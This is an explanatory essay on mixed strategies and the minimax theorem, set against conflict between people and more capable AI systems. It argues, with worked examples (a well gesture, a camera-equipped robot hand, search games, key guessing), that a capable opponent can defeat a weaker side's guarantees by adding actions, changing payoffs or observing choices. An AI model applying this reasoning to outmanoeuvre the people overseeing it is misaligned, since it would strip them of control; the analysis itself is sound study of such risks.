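# Changing the game: why guarantees from mixed strategies may not hold against a more capable opponent

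## What a mixed strategy guarantees and what it takes as given

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties each control part of what happens and want different outcomes. One of its oldest results concerns two opponents whose interests are completely opposed. A player who chooses at random, with the right probabilities, can guarantee at least a certain average result, even against an opponent who knows those probabilities and reasons far better. This is encouraging for the weaker side of a conflict, and would be for people in conflict with more capable AI systems, provided the opponent has to keep to the rules assumed in the proof. Much of the dispute is about whether a more capable opponent would have to do so.

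A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, what each knows when acting, and a payoff for every combination of actions. In *Games and Decisions*, a critical survey of the theory, Luce and Raiffa (1957) point out that this definition is demanding because someone must be able to name every variable that affects the outcome and every value it can take. An action may be as small as playing an ace or as large as a plan for a whole campaign. Game theorists can reduce even chess to a game in which each player chooses once by treating complete plans as single actions, but the list of actions then becomes very long. A player who faces ten distinguishable situations, with ten options in each, has ten billion complete plans, and Luce and Raiffa consider a game of that size exceedingly simple.

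### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, two players show a gesture at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and equal gestures tie. The following payoff matrix shows the whole game, with one player's actions in the rows and the other's in the columns. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
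|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the same figures with the signs reversed, so one player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. A player who always shows rock loses every round once the opponent notices, and any other pattern fails in the same way.

A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among one's actions at random with stated probabilities. Suppose that the row player gives each gesture a probability of one third. The opponent's average payoff from each reply is then:

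- rock: ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = 0
- paper: ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0
- scissors: ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = 0

Against a player who chooses each gesture with probability one third, every gesture earns zero on average, and so does any scheme for switching between them. Skill at prediction therefore gains the opponent nothing, because even knowing the probabilities for certain doesn't make one reply better than another. An uneven mix can be exploited. If a player shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper earns ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = ¼ a round on average, and an opponent who has worked out the proportions can earn that indefinitely.

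The uniform mix earns zero on average even against a weak opponent. A player who wants to profit from such an opponent has to deviate from the mix, which makes their play predictable.

People also find mixed strategies hard to carry out. Zhijian Wang of Zhejiang University and his colleagues had 360 students play 300 rounds each, in groups of six. According to MIT Technology Review's 2014 article *How to Win at Rock-Paper-Scissors*, the students showed each gesture about a third of the time, as the theory recommends. But winners tended to repeat their gesture, and losers tended to switch from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors to rock. An opponent who knows this habit can expect paper from someone who has just lost with rock, and show scissors. So besides getting the overall proportions right, a player must choose at random in every round, independently of earlier rounds,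 as the calculation above assumes.

### The minimax theorem

In rock-paper-scissors, the right mix is obvious from the symmetry of the table. Luce and Raiffa work through a small game without that symmetry. The action names here are arbitrary, and the figures are again payoffs to the row player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

A row player who always plays Top is guaranteed only 1, and one who always plays Bottom is guaranteed 2. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees an average of 2½, since the coin yields ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2½ against Left and ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2½ against Right. The opponent can limit the row player to the same average by playing Left with probability ¾, because both rows then average 2½. So the highest average the row player can guarantee equals the lowest average to which the opponent can limit the row player.

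The minimax theorem extends this agreement to every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. Every such game has a number v, called its value. One player has a mixed strategy that yields at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that concedes at most v on average whatever the first player does. Émile Borel introduced mixed strategies in the early 1920s and conjectured that the general claim was false. John von Neumann (1928) proved it in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games").

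In symbols, let aᵢⱼ be the payoff to the row player when row i meets column j. Let x = (x₁, …, xₘ) be the probabilities with which the row player chooses among m rows, and y = (y₁, …, yₙ) the probabilities with which the opponent chooses among n columns. The average payoff is E(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ, and the theorem is

max over x of [ min over y of E(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of E(x, y) ] = v.

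On the left, the row player commits to a mix first and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. Since the two sides are equal, a player with the best mix loses nothing by announcing it, and an opponent who can guess the mix gains no more than one who is told it.

For the row player's best mix x\* the theorem comes down to a set of n inequalities:

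Σᵢ xᵢ\* aᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j = 1, …, n.

This is the minimax guarantee. The best mixed strategy yields at least the value on average, whichever listed action the opponent takes. In the theorem, j runs only over the table's n columns, so the guarantee doesn't cover everything that "whatever the opponent does" would include in conversation. In rock-paper-scissors, n is 3. A fourth gesture would add a fourth column, and none of the three sums worked out above would apply to it.

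The value that the theorem guarantees can be a loss. If 3 is subtracted from every cell in Luce and Raiffa's example, the best mixes stay the same but the value falls from 2½ to −½. A row player who randomises perfectly then loses half a point a round on average, though no opponent can make that average worse. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero because the two players have the same actions and the same payoffs. A side that enters a conflict with fewer forces or worse options has no reason to expect a value of zero, and its best mix may only limit how much it loses.

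The guarantee also applies to averages, not to single rounds. A player with the uniform mix still loses one round in three. Over 300 rounds the standard deviation of the total score is about 14 points, so either player may well finish ten points ahead by luck alone, though the average per round stays near zero. In a contest that happens only once, luck has no chance to even out. Luce and Raiffa imagine a military commander who tells a congressional inquiry that he made a ruinous decision by throwing dice. They think this is a better defence than the inquiry would, because throwing dice may have been the right policy given what was at risk at the time. Their argument depends on what the payoffs measure. If they are sums of money, a player may not prefer a gamble that averages 2½ to a certain 2. The theory therefore takes payoffs to be utilities, numbers that already reflect how the player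 ranks gambles, including ruinous ones.

### What the theorem holds fixed

The minimax theorem applies to fixed games, meaning games whose actions, payoffs and information the players cannot change. The rules of a parlour game fix all three, but in other settings, treating each as fixed is an assumption about the world.

The first thing a mixed strategy takes as given is the list of possible actions. Luce and Raiffa found this list hard to specify in the first kind of conflict they tried to describe as a game, competition between producers. One of the most striking reasons is that a firm's options may change mid-game, as when an invention opens up a new range of activity. They found the same problem in war, where each side's choices are usually hard to describe exactly, and they thought it a deeper problem than the number of decisions in a campaign.

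The payoffs are also fixed, so neither player can change what a given pair of actions yields. The information is fixed too. Both players choose at once, or the second to move does not know what the first has chosen. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities of the mix, but it assumes the opponent cannot see which action was drawn before choosing.

Finally, the theory assumes that each player wants the highest average payoff throughout, and that each wants to prevent what the other wants. Luce and Raiffa doubted that war as a whole fits this description, since both sides presumably prefer a draw to mutual annihilation, though they thought that an air duel might fit as a first approximation. The guarantee requires the row player's own aims to stay fixed, because the figures in the table express them. It does not require a hostile opponent. The n inequalities hold column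 by column, so a player with the best mix gets at least v even from an opponent who is confused, generous or indifferent. But because the players' aims are opposed in a zero-sum game, the player cannot hope for more than v against a competent opponent.

The theory assumes that each player knows the entire table, including what the other wants, and Luce and Raiffa judged this assumption to be the real source of unreality in the model. The guaranteed floor requires only part of it. The opponent may be ignorant of the table, but the player who mixes must have the right one, or the calculation will yield the best mix for some other game. The worst case is unawareness, which means not having thought of a possibility at all. A player who thinks an action unlikely can still give it a column in the table and compute with it, but a player who is unaware of it can't.

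Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the field, acknowledged a related limit in the first chapter of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they wrote that "our theory is thoroughly static". They granted that a dynamic theory would be more complete and therefore preferable, but held that nobody could usefully build one before understanding the static side. By a static theory they meant one that finds equilibria, states with no tendency to change, and leaves aside how the parties reach them. They were probably not warning about opponents who rewrite the rules, but a theory that doesn't explain movement within a contest also doesn't explain how one contest turns into another.

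Luce and Raiffa did not think such limits were fatal. They compared the situation to a prediction in physics that assumes boundary conditions which may change while the process runs. The prediction holds only as long as the conditions do, but physicists still use it, often without being sure that the conditions will last.

### Two arguments

Among the uses of a mixed strategy Luce and Raiffa mention a hedge against the chance that one's opponent has more insight into one's behaviour than one had supposed. The same thought extends to an opponent of any capability, where capability means skill at finding and carrying out effective actions and is distinct from resources such as money, forces or equipment. Spelled out, the argument is this:

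1. The conflict between a weaker and a more capable side is a fixed zero-sum game with finitely many actions, and the weaker side knows its payoff matrix.
2. In every such game the weaker side has a mixed strategy that yields at least the value on average, whatever listed action the opponent takes.
3. The more capable side may predict the weaker side perfectly in every other respect, but it cannot foresee the result of a random draw.
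4. The value depends on the payoff matrix alone, and not on how well anyone predicts.
5. Therefore the weaker side can hold its average result at or above the value against any predictor, however capable.

The opposing argument has roots in the same book. Late in *Games and Decisions* Luce and Raiffa ask whether real conflicts are ever games in the strict sense, and conclude that most of the interesting ones are not. One of their reasons is that players may be wrong about each other's actions. A firm whose research has produced something new can keep quiet about it, and its competitors go on planning against a list that is out of date. Such a firm has changed the game: it has acted so that the contest has actions, payoffs, information or battlefields that the opponent's model of it lacked. The argument generalises from the firm to any opponent with the skill to do likewise:

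1. The minimax guarantee covers only the actions, payoffs and information in the model from which the weaker side computed its mix.
2. A more capable agent is better at finding and carrying out effective actions, and some of these add to the list of actions, alter the payoffs, move the contest or make the random draw irrelevant.
3. Real conflicts, unlike parlour games, have no rules that reliably prevent such changes.
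4. Some of the changes open to the more capable agent push the weaker side's average below the value that it had computed.
5. Therefore, in a real conflict with a more capable agent, the weaker side cannot rely on that value as a floor.

One can accept both the second argument and von Neumann's proof, because the argument is against the claim that the conflict is a fixed game whose matrix the weaker side knows. The argument also depends on its fourth premise, that some of the available changes do harm. Showing that an action is new does not establish that premise.

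## What a new action is worth to the player who gains it

In a zero-sum game, gaining an extra action never leaves a player worse off if they play well, and often it makes no difference. When it does help, it lowers the payoff the opponent can guarantee by exactly as much as it raises the player's own.

### The theorem on added actions

Suppose the player who gains the action chooses rows, so aᵢⱼ is that player's payoff, and the opponent chooses columns. The old table has m rows and value v. The new action adds a row with payoffs b₁, …, bₙ, and the enlarged table has value v′.

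The new value v′ is at least v, because the owner can still play the old best mix, giving the new action probability zero. The opponent has the same columns as before, so this mix still yields at least v against each of them, and v′ is by definition the most that the owner can guarantee. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, state that a player's value never falls as that player's own actions increase and never rises as the opponent's increase. They omit the proof as immediate. Rosenberg (2005), in *A Course In Game Theory*, a set of solutions to exercises in the textbook of that name, instead forbids the player an action. The player then maximizes over fewer options, so the maximum cannot be higher.

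The value rises exactly when the new action has an expected payoff above v against every mix that was optimal for the opponent in the old game. A mix y was optimal for the opponent if every old row has an expected payoff of at most v against it. If the new row also has an expected payoff of at most v against one of these mixes, so that Σⱼ bⱼyⱼ ≤ v, then the same bound applies to every row of the enlarged table, and v′ cannot exceed v. Conversely, if v′ = v, then by the minimax theorem the opponent has a mix against which all m + 1 rows have an expected payoff of at most v. That mix was already optimal in the old game because those rows include the original m.

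The condition uses the word "none" because a game can have many optimal mixes. Suppose the owner's only action scores 0 against both Left and Right, so every mix is optimal for the opponent. If the owner gains an action that scores 2 against Left and −1 against Right, the value stays at 0 because the opponent can play Right. But an opponent who had settled on Left loses 2 a round until they switch. A second new action, scoring −1 against Left and 2 against Right, would also leave the value at 0 if it were the only addition. But an owner who has both can toss a coin between them and average ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = ½ against either Left or Right, which raises the value to ½. Checking new actions one at a time can therefore miss the advantage they give together.

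### One player gains a well

The French game *pierre, papier, ciseaux, puits* has a fourth gesture, the well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose to it, while paper covers it and wins. Suppose that only one of the two players may use it. The owner's payoffs are then:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Well | 1 | −1 | 1 |

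Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. In the old game, this mix keeps the owner's average payoff at or below 0 only if s ≤ p (against rock), r ≤ s (against paper) and p ≤ r (against scissors). All three hold only if r = p = s, so the uniform mix is the opponent's only optimal mix in the old game. Against it, the well averages ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = ⅓. This is more than the old value of 0, so the value must rise.

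To find the new value, notice first that the owner has no further use for rock. The well does at least as well against every column and better against rock (in the usual term, it dominates rock). The opponent's best mix makes the owner's three remaining gestures equally good:

- paper: r − s = v′
- scissors: p − r = v′
- well: r − p + s = v′

The first two lines give r = s + v′ and p = s + 2v′. Since the probabilities sum to 1, s = ⅓ − v′, r = ⅓ and p = ⅓ + v′. Substituting these into the third line gives ⅓ − 2v′ = v′, so v′ = 1/9. The opponent therefore plays rock with probability 3/9, paper with 4/9 and scissors with 2/9. The owner's rock would average −2/9 against this mix.

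The owner can guarantee the same 1/9 by showing paper with probability 2/9, scissors with 4/9 and the well with 3/9:

- against rock: 2/9 − 4/9 + 3/9 = 1/9
- against paper: 4/9 − 3/9 = 1/9
- against scissors: −2/9 + 3/9 = 1/9

An opponent who knows all about the well, correctly recalculates the best mixed strategy and randomises perfectly still loses 1/9 of a point a round on average. Over 300 rounds the expected loss is about 33 points, with a standard deviation of about 15, so the opponent will seldom break even or come out ahead by luck. The minimax theorem still holds, but the expected payoff it guarantees the opponent is now −1/9 a round.

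The owner uses scissors more often than the well because the opponent plays more paper to guard against the well, and scissors beat paper. Part of the owner's gain therefore comes from the opponent's precautions. *Rock-Paper-Scissors Can Be Weird*, a forum post, gives a similar example in which a move that both players have is strengthened. In its game A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6, and then C improves so that it always beats A. The best mix for both players becomes A 1/7, B 5/7 and C 1/7, so they mostly play B, which still beats C with probability 0.6.

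### The further loss from not knowing

If the opponent doesn't know about the well and keeps playing the uniform mix, the player who has the well can play it every time and earn ⅓ a round on average. No other strategy would earn more because, as *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* notes, some single action is always a best reply to a fixed mix.

The opponent's loss of ⅓ therefore has two parts. The opponent loses 1/9 because only the other player has the well, and would lose this much even knowing about the well. The other 2/9 comes from not knowing about it, and the opponent can recover that part by finding out and recalculating.

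The loss can be split this way for any added action. An opponent who keeps an old optimal mix y concedes the larger of v and Σⱼ bⱼyⱼ. This is at least v′, because an informed opponent could still choose to keep y. The lasting worth of a new action is therefore at most what it can earn against the old mix, and it may be much lower, as a comparison of four possible gestures shows. In each case only one player gains the gesture.

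| New gesture | Its average against the uniform mix | New value | Further gain if the opponent is unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats rock, loses to paper and scissors | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Well: beats rock and scissors, loses to paper | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Beats rock, ties with paper and scissors | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Beats all three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The well and the third gesture are equally profitable against an opponent who has not heard of them. An informed opponent can answer the well with paper, but the third gesture never loses. The best reply to it is to show rock 1/6, paper 2/6 and scissors 3/6 of the time, which still loses 1/6 a round on average. Knowing about a gesture that beats everything does not help. So it matters a great deal to the weaker side whether a surprising action has a good counter, because if it does, most of the damage may end once the action is no longer a surprise.

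Exploiting an opponent's ignorance is also risky for the owner. The first use of the well reveals it, and an opponent who then switches to paper wins every round if the owner keeps playing the well. The owner's safe mix avoids this risk but earns only 1/9, even from an unaware opponent. As a compromise, the owner can toss a coin between scissors and the well. This averages 0 against rock or paper and ½ against scissors, so it earns 1/6 from the uniform mix and never averages less than the old value of 0.

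Luce and Raiffa discuss this kind of choice in general terms. They write that how much guaranteed payoff a player should give up to exploit an opponent's mistakes depends partly on a judgement of the opponent's intellect, and they place that judgement outside the mathematical model. They also point out that the mistakes may be bait. An opponent who had secretly learned of the well could keep playing the uniform mix while the stakes were low, then play paper when the stakes rose.

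### New actions that change nothing

The first gesture in the table beats rock but loses to paper and scissors, so it averages ⅓ − ⅓ − ⅓ = −⅓ against the uniform mix. That is below the game's old value of 0, so the value doesn't change. An opponent who keeps playing the uniform mix gains on average whenever the player uses the gesture, even without knowing that it exists. A new action therefore doesn't necessarily lower the opponent's guaranteed average payoff.

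*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) gives a more general construction that adds actions to both sides of a two-player game. Each new action is worse for its owner than every old action, whatever the other player does, so no Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) uses any of them. If an opponent did use one, the player would receive a high payoff, so the worst case for each old strategy is also unchanged. The enlarged game therefore has the same equilibria and the same best guarantees as the original.

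A player also gains nothing from a new action that only mixes actions they already have, even if it looks unfamiliar. *A Note on Gale, Kuhn, and Tucker's Reductions of Zero-Sum Games* (2017) describes an operation that replaces several actions with one composite action, which chooses among them with fixed probabilities. Against any mixed strategy the opponent uses, the composite gives the same expected payoff as mixing the original actions with those probabilities. If a player gains the composite and keeps the originals, the value of the game cannot change, because the player could already get the same results by mixing.

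A new gesture can beat, tie with or lose to each of the three old ones, which makes 27 possibilities. Because the uniform mix is the other player's only optimal mix in the old game, the value to the player who gains the gesture rises exactly when it beats more of the old gestures than it loses to. This is true of ten of the 27, so if new gestures turned up at random, most would be harmless. But an agent that can work out in advance what an action will yield can discard the other seventeen, which is largely why capability matters to the argument. The second argument's fourth premise, that some available changes push the weaker side below its computed value, is much more plausible for an opponent that searches and selects than for one that merely behaves unexpectedly. Real conflicts don't come with a complete list of possible actions, and how many harmful ones remain to be found in a given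 conflict is an empirical matter.

### Copying the new action

If both players have the well, it still dominates rock, since it does better against rock and the well and the same against paper and scissors. Both players can drop rock, which leaves three gestures in the familiar cycle, where paper beats the well, the well beats scissors, and scissors beat paper. The best mix gives each a probability of one third, and the value returns to 0.

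Copying a new action removes the other player's advantage, however strong the action is. When two players in a zero-sum game have the same actions and the same payoffs, neither can guarantee itself more than the other, because each could use whatever mix the other uses. If both have the gesture that beats all three others, both play it and tie every round. So a weaker side that can copy quickly doesn't need to find the new action first or understand why it works.

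A player who acquires the well also needs to change its mix, because choosing uniformly among the old three gestures still loses an average of ⅓ a round to an opponent who always shows the well. Copying the action doesn't recover earlier losses either. A player loses about 33 points on average over a hundred rounds without knowing about the well, and returning the game's value to 0 doesn't win those points back. Some actions are also hard to copy because they depend on equipment or skill that the other player lacks. That player's guaranteed average payoff then stays at its new, lower level for as long as the difference lasts.

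Both players must also be free to use the actions they share. *On semi-restricted Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Janson, 2024) analyses a match of 3n rounds in which one player must show each gesture exactly n times, while the other chooses freely. The restricted player has all three gestures and shows each a third of the time, as the theory recommends. But the opponent can count which gestures remain and knows the last one for certain. With best play, the unrestricted player gains about 1.466√n points on average, or nearly 15 points over 300 rounds. That is a little less than half of what a player gains from the well against an informed opponent, and it comes entirely from the restriction on the other player.

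### When an extra option harms its owner

The proof that v′ ≥ v assumes that the opponent already wants to hurt the new action's owner as much as possible, so the action cannot give the opponent a new reason to do so. In games that are not zero-sum, the opponent may be choosing something that suits both players, and may stop doing so when the owner's options change. In this table, each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

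| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| B | 5, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the row player has only A. The column player chooses L because it pays them 4 instead of 1, and both players receive 4. Then the row player gains B, and the column player knows it. B pays the row player more than A against either column (5 against 4, and 2 against 1), so the row player will choose B. The column player foresees this and chooses R, which pays them 1 instead of 0. The row player ends with 2, half of what they received without B. Rosenberg gives a nearly identical table, in which the extra row lowers the row player's payoff from 3 to 2.

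The column player's payoff also falls, from 4 to 1, so a new option can harm the opponent more than it harms the player who gains it.

In this example, the row player's guaranteed payoff rises from 1, the worst that R can do when A is the only action, to 2 when B is added. Leonardos and Melolidakis state the rule that extra actions never lower what their owner can guarantee, and it holds in all two-player games, not just zero-sum ones. An extra action can, however, lower its owner's equilibrium payoff. This can't happen in zero-sum games, where the equilibrium payoff equals the guaranteed payoff, so the distinction didn't matter for the well.

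B hurts the row player only if the column player knows about it. If B were secret, the column player would still choose L, and the row player would gain from B, earning 5. In a zero-sum game, disclosure can also reduce the payoff of the player who owns the new action, but never below the game's old value. An opponent who learns of the well, for example, cuts the owner's gain from ⅓ to 1/9, which is still above 0.

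The result changes again if the row player can make binding promises. Committing to A before the column player chooses would return both players to 4, and committing to a mix would earn the row player even more. Suppose the row player promises to play A with probability q and B otherwise. The column player then expects 4q from L and 1 from R, so prefers L when q is above ¼. By promising A just over a quarter of the time, the row player earns almost ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 5 = 4¾, more than was possible without B. This agrees with another result in Leonardos and Melolidakis, that a player who can commit first never loses by having more actions. The harm in the table occurs because the row player has B but cannot commit to limiting its use.

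Leonardos and Melolidakis use the Traveler's Dilemma as an example of harmful options. In the standard version, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 dollars for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, adds 2 dollars for the traveller who made it and deducts 2 from the other. If one traveller can claim only 100, the other's best claim is 99, and the first receives 97. If the first may claim any whole number in the range, each has a reason to undercut the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. In equilibrium, the 98 additional options therefore reduce the first traveller's payoff from 97 dollars to 2. But Leonardos and Melolidakis note that experiments do not support this equilibrium, and that people's claims are much closer to what both would prefer. How much an extra option harms its owner in practice therefore depends on whether people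 reason their way to the equilibrium.

A new action can turn a zero-sum game into one that is not zero-sum. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models a player who refines their view of the available options and discovers finer ones. In one example, this refinement turns a two-by-two zero-sum game into a three-by-two game and brings expected gains at equilibrium. The resulting game may be zero-sum only on average, and it can include options that both players prefer. The paper concludes that apparent zero-sum conflicts are fragile when players look at them more closely, though it accepts that artificial games such as chess and poker stay zero-sum.

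Both players may gain when a game is not zero-sum, but a guaranteed payoff is also easier to undermine. In a zero-sum game, an action that its owner would never have reason to use cannot lower the opponent's guarantee. In other games it can, as Leonardos and Melolidakis point out, because a guarantee has to cover every action the other player could take, including foolish ones. In the earlier example where the row player has only A, giving the column player a third action that pays both of them −10 would lower the row player's guaranteed payoff from 1 to −10, even though the column player would still prefer L and both would still expect 4.

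## When randomness protects and when it stops mattering

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing truly at random protects a player only against opponents who try to predict the choice, for example by studying the player's habits. An opponent with a camera pointed at the player's hand can observe the choice once it is made, and so can win every round without a new gesture. An opponent who has a gesture that beats all the others can win without predicting or observing anything.

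A short calculation for rock-paper-scissors shows why prediction and observation differ. Suppose the opponent identifies the player's gesture correctly with probability q, mistakes it for each of the other two equally often, and always shows whatever beats the gesture they think they have identified. If the player shows rock, there are three cases:

- with probability q, the opponent identifies rock, shows paper and wins
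- with probability (1 − q)/2, the opponent takes it for paper, shows scissors and loses
- with probability (1 − q)/2, the opponent takes it for scissors, shows rock and ties

The opponent's average payoff is therefore q × 1 + (1 − q)/2 × (−1) + (1 − q)/2 × 0 = (3q − 1)/2. This is 0 when q = ⅓, ¼ when q = ½ and 1 when q = 1. An opponent who is right 41% of the time earns about 1/9 a round, as much as the owner of the well earns from an informed opponent.

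Paper and scissors give the same result, so the player's mix does not appear in the formula. Randomising helps only if it keeps q low. It protects fully against prediction if the draw is uniform and independent of everything the forecaster knows, because q is then exactly ⅓ for every forecaster. It does not help against an opponent with a camera, since a randomly chosen rock looks the same as a habitual one.

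### Prediction and human habits

A sequence can look irregular and still be predictable. A player who takes gestures from the digits of pi will show no obvious pattern, but an opponent who guesses the source can work out every later gesture. The same is true of most random numbers that computers produce. Unlike a fair die, a program calculates its numbers from a starting number, the seed, and anyone who obtains the seed and knows the method can repeat the calculation. When a player relies on such a source, the protection depends on keeping it secret as well as on getting the proportions right.

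People who choose without such aids usually leave patterns. In *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors*, Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) had 31 pairs of people play 480 games each. Rock was the most frequent choice for 52% of the players, and scissors for 15%. The researchers also predicted each player's next choice from their previous ones using a Markov chain, a simple statistical model of which choice tends to follow which. For most players, the model was right more than a third of the time.

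The human opponents seem to have made little use of these patterns. The researchers recorded the electrical activity of both players' brains and found no information in either player's recording, before the result appeared, about what the other was going to choose. They took this as a sign that players could not predict their opponent's choice better than chance. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that an imperfect mix may be safe against one opponent yet exploitable by another who is better at finding patterns.

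A forecaster also has to learn a particular player's habits. The students in the experiment that MIT Technology Review described tended to move from rock to paper after losing. Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, found the opposite habit in people playing a computer that chose at random. Their participants were more likely to switch to scissors after losing with rock, and tended to switch to paper after a draw. A forecaster who relied on either result without checking it against the player could do worse than one who ignored both.

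Some evidence suggests that people can randomise well. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* measures randomness by how little a sequence can be compressed, since a computer can store a patterned sequence in less space. On this measure, people playing rock-paper-scissors produced sequences that were statistically indistinguishable from a computer's pseudo-random ones. They did no better when told that the computer was using their past patterns against them, and the skill did not carry over to tasks outside the game. Their most common fault was avoiding long runs of the same choice. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* also reports roughly random behaviour at group level against opponents that nobody could exploit, but notes that the experiment tested for only a few specific biases.

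That caution applies to any test of randomness. A sequence that passes has none of the patterns that the test can detect, but a more capable forecaster may look for others. People facing such a forecaster would do better to throw a die than to trust their own sense of randomness. But the player still has to make the gesture that the die selects.

### Observing the choice

Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that beats people at rock-paper-scissors every time (*High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System*, 2015). A high-speed camera films the human hand, and a computer identifies its shape every 2 milliseconds by finding a fingertip and counting the fingers along a line just behind it. The robot hand then forms the winning gesture, without predicting the person's move.

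The researchers filmed a round at 3,000 frames a second. The human player took about 60 milliseconds to change the shape of their hand. The robot began to move about 30 milliseconds after the human did and completed its gesture within another 30, so the two hands finished at nearly the same moment. Katsuki and colleagues put human visual recognition at about 30 frames a second, or one frame every 33 milliseconds, and concluded that people cannot notice the delay. Boing Boing (2015), in a post about the robot's third version, quoted a description from the same laboratory that puts the robot's recognition time at 1 millisecond.

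In the formula, q is 1, so the robot earns a full point a round. A human who rolls a die to choose each move loses as often as one who always shows rock.

Gizmodo's *Japanese researchers create an unbeatable rock-paper-scissors playing robot* attributed the robot's success to cheating, and several readers commenting on Schneier (2019), *Rock-Paper-Scissors Robot*, agreed. The ordinary rules support this view, because both players are supposed to choose without knowing the other's choice, and the robot waits to find out. Another reader instead concluded that one should not assume the other side is playing exactly the same game.

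In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent who sees the human player's gesture first can follow a rule that assigns a reply to each gesture, such as paper against rock, scissors against paper and rock against scissors. With three possible replies to each of three gestures, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such rules, so the payoff matrix has 27 columns. Three of them are the original columns, in which the opponent shows the same gesture regardless. The column for the winning rule contains a loss for the human in every row. The uniform mix, which was optimal in the original three-column game, now loses every round like any other mix, so the value of the game to the human is −1.

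So the robot cheats at the game people think they are playing, and it also plays a different game. The distinction matters mainly if somebody can enforce the rule. A referee with a camera like the researchers' could disqualify the robot, but one relying on human eyesight would see two hands moving together. Where there is no referee, as in war, a justified complaint about cheating doesn't change the payoff.

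The human player can still respond by hiding the choice. If both players write their gestures on paper and unfold the papers together, the camera has nothing to read, so the table has three columns again and the uniform mix guarantees an average of zero. Another of Schneier's readers suggested a feint, starting with rock and changing to scissors after a slight delay. This is unlikely to work, because the measured times show that a person needs about 60 milliseconds to change gesture, long enough for the robot to recognise the change and finish its reply.

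A choice has to stay hidden from the moment a player makes it until the player acts on it. In the experiment by Moerel and colleagues, players had two seconds to decide before the buttons became available, and recordings of a player's brain during that time already carried some information about that player's own choice. The signal was weak, and the researchers found it by averaging four games at a time, so they were a long way from reading the choice in a single round. But if someone with better equipment could do that, it would make no difference whether the player had chosen by habit or with a die.

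### Not needing to know

Sometimes the opponent can ignore the random choice altogether. Suppose someone hides in one of n places and a searcher can check k of them. If the hider chooses uniformly at random, the searcher finds them with probability k/n, whichever places the searcher checks. The hider can't do better, because a searcher who also chooses uniformly at random finds them with probability k/n wherever they hide. The value of the game is therefore k/n.

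With ten places, the hider's chance of staying safe is:

| Places the searcher can check | Hider's chance of staying safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

The hider's choice is equally random in every row, and the searcher learns nothing about it before looking. When k reaches 10, the randomness no longer protects the hider, because the searcher looks everywhere.

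The uniform mix is best for every k below n, so a hider who believes the searcher can check one of ten places, when they can check nine, still hides in the right way. Their mistake is relying on hiding. If they had known that their chance of staying safe was 10% rather than 90%, they might have run away or tried to negotiate.

Even good odds get worse with repetition when a single discovery ends the game. A hider who moves to a new random place each day, with k = 1, stays safe for a week with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and for thirty days with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Moving is still better than staying put. A searcher who knew that the hider never moved could check a different place each day and would find the hider by the tenth day, while a hider who keeps moving has a 35% chance of lasting ten days.

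A searcher can check more places (raise k) by adding people, which takes resources, or by finding a faster way to search, which takes capability. Someone who discovers that a thermal camera can check every room from the street has raised k to n, the total number of hiding places, without hiring anyone. The hider can respond by raising n. But against a searcher who checks ten places, a hider needs a hundred to have a 90% chance of not being found, and a building or a forest may not have that many.

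### Why a long key resists guessing

In cryptography, the hider can add hiding places with almost no effort. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can recover it, and a key is a string of binary digits, or bits. Each extra bit takes the user one more coin toss and doubles the number of possible keys. A key of 128 random bits is one of 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

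Suppose an attacker can test a billion billion keys a second. In a year they test about 3.2 × 10²⁵, so k/n is about one in eleven trillion. Greater intelligence does not improve these odds if guessing is all the attacker can do, because every key is equally likely and a wrong guess rules out only itself. This is the strongest example of how a random choice can protect a weaker party, who can make such a key by flipping a coin repeatedly.

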